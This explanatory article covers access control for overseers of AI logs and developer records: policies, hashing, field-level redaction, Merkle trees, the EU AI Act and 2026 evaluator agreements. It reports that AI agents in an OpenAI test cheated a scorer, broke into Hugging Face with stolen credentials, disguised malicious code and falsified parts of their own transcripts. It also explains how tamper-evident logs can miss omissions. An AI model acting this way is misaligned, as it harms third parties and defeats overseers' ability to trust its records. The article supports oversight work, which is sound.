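# Access control for oversight of AI system logs and internal records

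## The records, their readers and what can go wrong

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may read or change which data. In AI oversight, the data are the logs an AI system produces as it works and the internal documents of the company that builds or runs it (the developer). The developer usually holds all of these records. Overseers are people entitled to see some of them in order to check the system or the developer, such as safety staff, outside evaluators, incident investigators and regulators. Few overseers need every record, and even fewer need permanent access. Somebody therefore has to decide who can read what, enforce that decision, and end access when it is no longer needed.

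A single investigation can involve too many records for anyone to approve access to them one at a time, so access has to follow policies. A policy is a rule that uses labels to set which readers may read which records. Labels are descriptive tags on a record, such as its type, week or sensitivity. One such investigation followed a break-in in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists their main material as about 1,300 transcripts of single agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another. The team had to hand much of the analysis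 to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

### What there is to read

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools such as a browser or a mail account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists in detail the records an agent leaves behind. Most of them are in the activity log, which holds the inputs and outputs of the model and of each component around it. The log includes the prompts (the user's request and the developer's standing instructions), any web pages or files the model took in, and the final outputs. It also includes tool calls, each consisting of a request to a tool and the reply, and often a reasoning transcript, or chain of thought, which is the intermediate text a model generates on the way to an answer or an action. Timestamps, session identifiers and version numbers link these records.

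An investigator can learn much more from some of these records than from others. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into flaws in the system's design, circumstances of its use, and errors in carrying out the task. Reasoning transcripts bear on all three, while a user's prompt bears only on the circumstances. They use the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories describe what happened but not how or why Copilot complied. To find that out, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning transcript, and the change log for Microsoft's defences. Even then, some doubt would remain, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

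Other records date from before a model's release or never concern the public product. Training runs produce data, settings and notes of interventions. Evaluation runs, which test what a model can do or tends to do, produce transcripts and scores. Automated monitors raise alerts about suspicious behaviour, and staff write policies, risk assessments and minutes. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces OpenAI's list of what one outside assessor can access, which includes training intervention records, evaluation results and flagged behaviours. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for opening such early material on the grounds that tests on the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator that would gain from this access, but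 its point about timing still holds.

Access rules help only if the records still exist. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it had detected a usage policy violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. An investigator who arrives six weeks after an incident may find that the records are gone.

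### Who reads it, and how much

Internal staff have the widest access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) follows the professional standards for internal auditors, which call for unrestricted access to the data, systems and people the work requires. Outside evaluators examine a model or a developer's practices by agreement. Incident investigators want detailed records from a short period. A regulator's inspector has a legal power that may cover only some events. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, add users and affected third parties, who may need only the one action that affected them and a way to have it corrected. They doubt that a single trace can serve all these audiences, because a full trace may expose sensitive data and a summary may omit evidence a reader needs to dispute a decision.

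Letting even serious overseers read everything would most obviously expose user data, since activity logs contain names, correspondence and whatever else people type. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose redacted logs for ordinary incident reports and fuller ones for investigators who ask. Full access could also expose trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions information on computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and adds that some safety information could be useful to malicious actors. A transcript in which testers coax a model into describing a working attack is evidence about the model, but anyone who reads it could also learn how to carry out the attack. Even the "employee-level" access that Anthropic gave METR in October 2026 excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic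 grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Giving outsiders no access is worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that published information rarely lets a reader work out the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. It accepts that many safety details should stay confidential. To avoid leaving developers "checking their own homework", it proposes that an independent auditor read the confidential material and publish conclusions.

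The access an auditor needs depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit, varying the auditor's access to the model's internals, number of queries and computing capacity. Deeper access was decisive for detecting a developer who passed off false answers as the model's own, while queries and computing capacity mattered more for estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. The experiments covered access to models and left logs and documentation as a possible extension, so the results apply to records only by analogy. Still, they suggest that it is better to set access for each task than to give every auditor the same level.

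### Some terms from computer security

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether that person may do what they ask. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two apart because a valid login proves identity but not permission. Access control expresses and enforces authorization, whether through a list kept with the record or a token that the reader carries. Under the long-standing principle of least privilege, each party should have only the access its task requires, so a program whose task is to summarise documents should not also be able to edit them.

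Encryption turns a record into ciphertext that can't be read without the right key. In symmetric encryption, the same secret key encrypts and decrypts the record, so every reader must have it. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a record with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Symmetric encryption is much faster, so practical systems usually encrypt the record with a new symmetric key and use public-key encryption only to protect that short key.

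Hashing condenses a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hash as a fingerprint that changes if the file does. If the hash is strong, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash, or recover the file's contents from it unless those contents are easy to guess. A digital signature is a mark someone makes on a file with a private key, and anyone with the public key can check it.

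### Five records and four readers

A small invented example shows how the designs differ. A developer holds five records from weeks 28 and 29. Ana, a member of its internal safety staff, may read all of them. Ben, an outside investigator, may read the tool calls from week 28. His colleague Chloe joins later and may read the reasoning transcripts from week 29. Dev, a regulator's inspector, may read any record tagged as linked to a reported incident.

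| Record | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: tool call, week 28 | yes | yes | no | no |
| R2: reasoning transcript with user data, week 28 | yes | no | no | no |
| R3: tool call, week 29 | yes | no | no | no |
| R4: reasoning transcript, week 29 | yes | no | yes | no |
| R5: monitoring alert with trade secrets, week 29, tagged to a reported incident | yes | no | no | yes |

Even this small table shows several difficulties. Chloe's policy has to combine record type and week. If it used only the type, she could also read R2 and its user data, and if it used only the week, she could also read R3 and R5. Ben and Chloe share an employer, so a rule based only on employer cannot distinguish them. Dev can read R5 despite its trade secrets because Dev's policy depends only on the incident tag. That tag can also be added late. If Ana links R3 to the incident in week 31, Dev should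 be able to read R3 from then on, even though nobody has changed Dev's permissions.

### Four ways to fail

Access control exists to prevent over-reading. For example, Ben might open R3 because the server never checked the week, or because someone wrote his policy as "tool calls" with no further limits. In the second case, every check passes but the policy is too broad. Over-reading can harm the users whose data he sees, the developer, or the public if the material is hazardous and leaks.

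In silent withholding, by contrast, the developer keeps back a record that an overseer is entitled to read, and the overseer does not notice. For example, if week 28 contained a second tool call that never reached the store, Ben would read R1, find it in order, and have no reason to ask for more. When withholding is open, the overseer knows that a passage is missing and can object, or can say in public that the conclusions rest on incomplete evidence.

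Cryptography alone does not expose missing entries. Zhao constructs a case in which an agent's log is signed and each entry contains a hash of the one before. The log passes every check and records three emails, but the mail gateway's own record shows four. Entries can also go missing by accident, and in a companion example a storage migration loses an hour of another log. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over an agent's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all of them. Everyday logs are weaker still. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) observes that they guarantee neither completeness nor evidence of tampering.

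Alteration means that a record's contents are changed before it reaches the overseer. For example, someone deletes a sentence from R4 before Chloe opens it. A hash will reveal the edit if someone other than the editor already had the original record's hash, but it does not protect against a record that was false from the start. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. In Zhao's formal model, the audited side may omit actions but never invents them. The July transcripts suggest that this assumption is too generous when the agent can influence its own log.

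Stale access is permission that remains after the reason for it has ended. For example, Ben's investigation closes in August, but his login or key still opens R1 in November. This can happen without any wrongdoing if nobody revokes his access. Any copies Ben made while he was allowed to read R1 are even harder to deal with, because cancelling his key does not delete a file from his laptop.

In AI oversight, the organisation holding the records is often the one under examination. Most access control is designed on the assumption that the organisation running the server is honest and that the danger comes from readers, as when a bank protects its ledgers from thieves and its own clerks. An AI developer writes and labels the records, runs the server and often picks the readers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports, for example, that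 OpenAI may withhold information from one of its assessors on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that reflect this suspicion. Auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company they audit only at the highest level, and in January 2026 the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A company can deceive auditors without forging anything. If the developer leaves the incident tag off R5, for example, every permission check works as designed, but Dev never learns that the alert exists.

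## What outside overseers are allowed to read in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let several groups of outsiders, like the investigator Ben in the invented example, read internal records on terms they negotiated with each group. Those terms show which limits an access policy must be able to express.

Before the summer, outsiders often saw only a nearly finished model. Apollo Research describes the usual practice as testing the final version shortly before release. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, for example, it could query the final model and a "railfree" version and read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire about risks, but no logs of what its own agents had been doing inside the company. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before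 publication.

### Six days at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face gave outsiders a reason to ask for AI system logs. METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research under contract, planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

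OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from that week. The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning, and METR used them to reconstruct how one agent set up an unsanctioned message board on 8 July. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments then used the board to help one another cheat on a hacking test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Tool calls alone would have shown the attack, but METR would have had to guess the motive. The most common reason in the agents' reasoning transcripts was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

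However, the investigators' agreement covered only that week. In a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI described agents using unsanctioned boards in training since May, and a compromise of its own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. The agreement didn't cover either of these, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The report therefore provides strong evidence of what the agents did in one week but can't establish how typical that week was.

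The investigators also had no access to the model behind most of the activity, an unreleased system that the report calls HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent. The investigators could not query HPIM, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That may well have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could not test whether HPIM behaved the same way in slightly different situations.

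The AI agents that did much of the team's reading mostly ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the incident. Greenblatt later wrote, according to Mother Jones, that their outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". In one episode, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, used to check the first, suggested that the summary was if anything too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. The investigators found no sign that either analysis agent had understated the deception on purpose. For access control, this means that permission for three people also has to cover the software that reads for them.

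The report opens with a redaction statement, which says that OpenAI removed no additional information important to the conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. METR and Redwood took no payment. They told Reuters that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also said that their judgement calls in drafting and redacting had been influenced by a worry that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. This candid admission makes the redaction statement less conclusive. Readers have to trust the investigators' view of what was important, even where cryptography could make a redaction detectable.

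On 28 July, four weeks before the report appeared, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which outlined the questions such an investigation should answer, the access it might require and how to share the findings. A propensity is something a model tends to do across many situations, so establishing one usually requires changing the situation and running the model again. In October, according to Mother Jones, METR specified that someone testing an unreleased model should ideally get roughly the same code and infrastructure as a staff member researching such questions, from the training code to the simulation tools. The August team's access fell short of that standard because it had rich records but could not experiment on the model that mattered most.

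In a separate exercise that summer, from 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI gave the same two nonprofits more access to code but less freedom to publish. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and issued devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. Unlike in the earlier exercise, the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions independently.

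### Employee-like access, promised and delivered

In September both companies went further and promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and the company pledged employee-level access. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September by promising "employee-like access". Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Reuters reports that Anthropic was then still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it. In October Anthropic gave METR employee-level access, with the exclusions already described, such as customer data and model architecture.

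OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four research organisations that test or study AI models. In its post, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI promises access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. The table gives the main terms. Two rows mention reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs.

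| Assessor | Question | Records within reach | Bounds | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, reinforcement learning transcripts, intervention records, flagged behaviours | Six people, four months; agreed claims, models and periods | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
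| METR | What misaligned behaviour did one training run produce? | Samples of checkpoints, training and evaluation transcripts, monitoring records | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, under OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks from early December | One report; nothing on internal-only models |
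| Goodfire | What do a model's internals show during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some lessons made public |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. To answer them, Apollo can read relevant code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and any existing reasoning traces, and can query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI can still withhold material on the grounds already mentioned, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*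 reports that it has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable.

The same agreement also restricts conversations with OpenAI's employees. OpenAI picks whom Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish anything it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo calls these rights to describe its own working conditions "meta-transparency".

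Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* similarly promises that Transluce will publish what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. The team can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI reviews each embedded staff member beforehand for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted findings. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. The announcement says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

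METR's assessment is narrower in subject but leaves METR free to set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed "a broad survey of misalignment". A further assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still had no agreed scope in November. Goodfire's role differs from the rest because the main readers of its work are OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares it to contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire may make the models safer without giving the public much of a check on OpenAI.

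### The dispute over scope and redaction

The companies' main worry is that an evaluator will carry proprietary information to a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI compete over methods worth a great deal of money, and a training log can reveal a method as easily as a failure. Reuters' sources say the safeguards under discussion in October included having company employees watch embedded teams at work and limiting evaluators' work for rival developers. Disclosure could also help malicious actors. Companies in other industries routinely bar contractors from sharing confidential information without consent.

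Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' published reports. By 8 October, according to one of these sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted. Anthropic disputed the description, saying that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

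In its defence, OpenAI says that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet. A spokesperson told National Public Radio that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they can use a procedure to get OpenAI to confirm things they learn informally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also has sections on dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and responsible disclosure.

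Critics object that the company being assessed decides what is confidential and what is relevant. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told National Public Radio that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In September, evaluators issued an open letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have since signed it.

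The argument intensified in October, when OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, all of whom had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason was that they had shared information improperly in an outside collaboration on safety. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified but expects them to discourage other employees from talking to assessors. The researchers publicly criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and said the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week outside auditors were bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why, given what Altman had already promised, and got no good answer. The researchers' criticism of the limits on outside access could be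 right even if they did share information improperly.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the scope of Apollo's access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had read the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while talks were still open. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, had contact with staff, and could ask for more. Nightingale called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not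 reach a conclusion.

Neither side publicly named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so an outsider can't tell whose account is closer to the truth. A written policy listing the records overseers may read, along with a log of requests and answers, would let people settle much of this dispute by checking the facts. Meta-transparency helps in the same way by letting evaluators report the limits they run into, but it doesn't help with records the developer never mentions.

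### Two scales for describing access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., January 2026) proposes common names for three levels of access. At AL1, the evaluator can only query the model from outside and gets minimal information about it. AL2 gives partial access to the model's internals and substantial information. AL3 gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information.

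The three-level access scale suits tests of what a model can do, but it fits incident investigations less well because each higher level adds both access to the model and information about it. In August, METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning but could not query the main model at all, a combination that matches none of the levels.

The four assurance levels from Brundage and colleagues, AAL-1 to AAL-4, range from audits of limited duration to continuous verification. A six-week pilot in which the company selects the records belongs near the bottom, even if everyone involved is candid. Both scales would help a reader compare audits, but they are much too general for a server to use when deciding whether Chloe may open R4.

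### What the law requires

All the access described so far depends on the developer's agreement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September, includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures, but Reuters notes that it did not specify how the reviews should work. The European Union's AI Act gives public authorities a right to read certain records even if the developer does not agree.

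Most of the EU AI Act's logging duties concern high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in a regulated product. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider, roughly the company that puts the system on the market, must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

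Article 21 of the Act lets a competent authority make a reasoned request for the documents needed to show that a system complies, and for the logs the provider controls. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data, as far as their task requires it. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other tests and documents or found them insufficient.

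Article 78 requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, protect trade secrets and source code, and delete the data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Few access systems can enforce the deletion duty, because it applies to copies the authorities already hold.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed these duties for providers of high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test, so the logging duties would probably not have covered them even without the delay.

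General-purpose models, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic build, fall under separate provisions of the EU AI Act. Article 91 lets the European Commission request documentation and any other information it needs to assess a provider's compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient or if the Commission is investigating systemic risks. It can get access through a query interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An organisation such as METR could therefore gain legal access if the Commission appointed it, but the Act gives it no right to access of its own.

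### What an access policy has to express

The first limit in these cases is the type of record. Transluce may read selected alignment tests and past transcripts, Apollo may read training intervention records, and none of the four November assessors may read Slack. Record types have to be defined fairly narrowly, because a rule covering all "training records" would open far more than any of these agreements allows. Each record also needs a label for its model or training run, because METR's November access covers only one run.

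A time window limits a reader to records of events from a set period. The August investigators, for example, could read records from 7 to 13 July. An end date limits how long the reader has access. Transluce's six weeks of access end in January, but the transcripts it reads may be from much earlier. A policy that confused the two could cut off an investigator who still needs old records, or let someone read last July's records indefinitely.

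Limits by person are just as common. OpenAI approves individual members of Transluce's team, so "works for Transluce" is too broad a rule. Purpose appears in almost every agreement as the question the evaluators came to answer, and in Article 78 as the reason for deleting data afterwards. A policy for METR's November assessment might combine all of these conditions:

`type is training transcript, evaluation transcript or monitoring record`
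`AND run is the largest reinforcement learning run`
`AND events fall within the agreed period`
`AND reader is on the approved list`
`AND purpose is the alignment assessment`
`AND today is no later than the agreed end date`

Limits on a record's type, run or period work only if somebody labels each record correctly. The approved list depends on who the reader is, and the end date needs only a clock that both sides trust. Limits on purpose are harder to enforce. A computer can check that a request carries the right project name, but it can't check why an evaluator is reading a record or stop her from using what she learned for something else. Restrictions on publication are hard to enforce for the same reason. Transluce may study an internal-only model but must keep the results out of its public report, and that requirement can be enforced only through the contract.

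The access policy must also be easy to change during an assessment. METR's investigators needed more transcripts after their first visit, and both Apollo and Transluce can request access beyond the initial terms. If each extension takes a week to put into effect, assessors can spend much of a six-week assessment waiting.

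## The unit of access: records, fields and redactions

An access policy can open anything from a whole system down to a single sentence. The broadest permission covers everything one model or product has logged. A narrower one covers a single run, as in METR's November assessment. Still narrower permissions cover a single record (such as R1), one field within it (such as the recipient of an email), or a passage within a longer text. Smaller units expose less material that the reader's task doesn't require, but somebody has to decide what each unit contains.

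In many logging designs, the smallest unit of access is a whole record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, encrypts the contents of each logged event and lets the holder disclose events one at a time. The log entries in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) have fixed fields for the time, model, dataset and deployment, and a free-form "details" field. A server can easily filter on the fixed fields, but most of the sensitive material is likely to be in the details field.

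### Why whole records are too coarse

Suppose R1, the tool call Ben may read, is an email an AI agent sent for a customer. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) uses an email to show why a single label for the whole action fails. The recipient's address identifies a person, but checking whether the agent wrote to someone outside the company requires knowing something about the address. The number of attachments is useful and identifies nobody. The subject line may contain a patient's number, and none of the policies Oswal examined used the subject line. No rule Oswal had seen needed the body.

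Oswal classifies each field separately. If the developer gave the whole email one label, "sensitive" would keep Ben from checking the rule about outside recipients, while "open" would let him check it but also show him the patient's number.

### Three tiers and one digest

Oswal's design is part of a system, now in a few private pilots, that checks agents' actions before they happen. An agent proposes an action, a policy engine allows or refuses it, and a ledger records the decision. The ledger is append-only, so nobody can later remove a patient's number from it without breaking the chain of hashes. The client, which is software on the customer's side, therefore strips out sensitive values before it sends anything.

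For each type of action, a table assigns every field to a tier. Fields in the policy tier leave the customer's system unchanged, because rules need them and they identify nobody. Derived fields matter to a rule but do identify someone, so the client sends only a projection, which is a less revealing value computed from the original. Payload fields have no use in any rule and stay behind. Oswal's own test case works like this:

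| Field | Original value | Tier | What the client sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Jane.Doe@Customer.COM | derived | customer.com |
| Body size | 2,048 bytes | policy | 2,048 |
| Attachments | two file hashes | derived | 2 |
| Subject | patient 778812 discharge summary | payload | nothing |

The other projections reduce a payee to whether it is on the approved list, a web address to its host and the general shape of its route, and a file path to its directory. Oswal's reference set has 19 fields across five types of action, with 11 in the policy tier, six derived and two payload. The eight derived and payload fields never leave in their original form. Oswal wrote the policies behind these figures, so they are weak evidence about other organisations.

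A field that the table doesn't mention counts as payload. If a programmer adds a field for blind-copied recipients and forgets to classify it, rules about it won't match, but nothing leaks. The client also refuses a projection it doesn't recognise rather than substituting a similar one. These defaults protect users well but suit an overseer less, because a developer could hide a field by never classifying it.

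Before the client removes anything, it puts the complete parameters into a standard text format and computes their hash:

`digest = SHA-256(standard form of all the original parameters)`

The digest is a commitment, a short value that fixes the content without revealing it. The ledger stores the digest beside the decision. An auditor who later receives the full email can recompute the digest and confirm that the email is the same one.

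The client hashes everything before removing any fields, so an entry stays valid when disclosure rules change. If the client had removed the subject first and the company decided in March that auditors may read subjects, nobody could check a January subject against the January entry. Entries from before and after the change would also commit to different sets of fields, so a verifier would need the tier table that applied on each date, and an attacker could tamper with that table. Because the client hashes first, Oswal was able to add the tiers without invalidating the entries already in the ledger.

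Other recent designs use the same order for different purposes. *Mandato* (2026) stores hashes of the sensitive values in an agent's tool calls, so that an organisation can disclose the values later without keeping personal data in bulk. *aiAuthZ* (2026) erases the encrypted contents of old entries when their retention period ends but keeps the entries. The log can still be verified because each entry's hash covers a digest of the contents. An investigator can then prove that a record existed and what the system decided, but can't read the record's contents.

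### A projection that leaked

Oswal's first projection for file paths let through the identifier it was supposed to remove. It replaced any part of a path that looked like an identifier, such as a string of digits, and kept the rest. It missed the number in the sample file name `patient-record-778812` because the number was attached to ordinary words, so it passed on the whole name. A test caught the error by searching the entire output for the number.

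The corrected version drops the last part of every path, so a policy can no longer single out spreadsheet files within a directory. Oswal concludes that dropping a whole component is safer than cleaning it, because cleaning works only if the programmer has thought of every format.

A projection can also reveal too much when it works as designed. A call to a specialist medical service shows that the matter concerns someone's health, even if every person's name is removed. Oswal offers no remedy, because checking a rule about which services an agent may call requires the service's name.

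### Trust in whoever computes the digest

Only the client has the full parameters, so the server has to record whatever digest the client sends. A dishonest client could send one email and submit the digest of another. Oswal gives several reasons to accept this risk. The client has to authenticate itself, so the ledger shows which system made the claim. The customer runs the client, so a false digest would falsify evidence about the customer's own system. The customer can also keep the originals and recompute the digests.

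These arguments work for a customer who distrusts the company running the ledger. They are much weaker when a developer under examination runs the client, because the developer may want to falsify evidence about itself and is the only one with the originals.

Oswal proposes, but has not built, a zero-knowledge proof that the projections come from the parameters behind the digest. The proof would show this without revealing the parameters, and it would prevent a developer from committing to one email and reporting the domain of another. Proving that the agent sent the email would still require an outside record, such as the mail gateway's.

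### Opening one field at a time

Another drawback of a single digest over the whole record is that Ben can check it only if he receives every field. To let him verify just one field, the developer has to commit to each field separately. *Acta Signed Receipts* (Farley, 2026) describes a way to do this. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that no standards body has endorsed.

R2 is a reasoning transcript with user data, which the original example closed to Ben. Suppose it has four fields: the user's `country`, whether a monitor `flagged` the record, the `model`, and the `text` of the reasoning. The developer now agrees to show Ben `flagged` and `model`. When the developer first stored R2, it generated a salt, a random string, for each field and hashed each field's name, salt and value together. It then combined the hashes in pairs until one remained:

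`L1 = H(country, salt 1, value 1)`
`L2 = H(flagged, salt 2, value 2)`
`L3 = H(model, salt 3, value 3)`
`L4 = H(text, salt 4, value 4)`
`root = H(H(L1, L2), H(L3, L4))`

This structure is a Merkle tree. The four field hashes are its leaves, and the developer signs the root as part of the record. To open two fields, the developer sends Ben their names, salts and values, along with L1 and L4. Ben computes L2 and L3, combines them with L1 and L4, and compares the resulting root with the signed one. If the developer had changed `flagged` from yes to no after signing, the roots would differ.

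Ben can also see that two more leaves exist and haven't been opened for him, so he knows that fields are being withheld. He can't read the fields' names from the leaves, because each name is inside its hash. To work out which fields they are, he would also need a published list of fields for each type of record. As with any hash, this doesn't reveal cuts made before hashing.

The salt protects fields with few possible values. There are only about 200 countries, so without a salt Ben could hash each country's name and see which result matched L1. A random 128-bit salt makes that search infeasible, because he would have to guess the salt as well. The Internet standard *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell) recommends at least 128 bits and requires a new salt for every field. If two fields shared a salt, opening one would expose the other to guessing.

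Oswal's digest has no salt, so a reader who can narrow a short record down to a few possibilities can hash each one and compare it with the digest. The missing salt hardly matters for a record with long, unpredictable contents. *Modification tolerant signature schemes* (2022), which covers signatures that stay valid after someone removes part of a document, notes that one earlier scheme did not meet the usual privacy requirements because it leaked the original message's hash.

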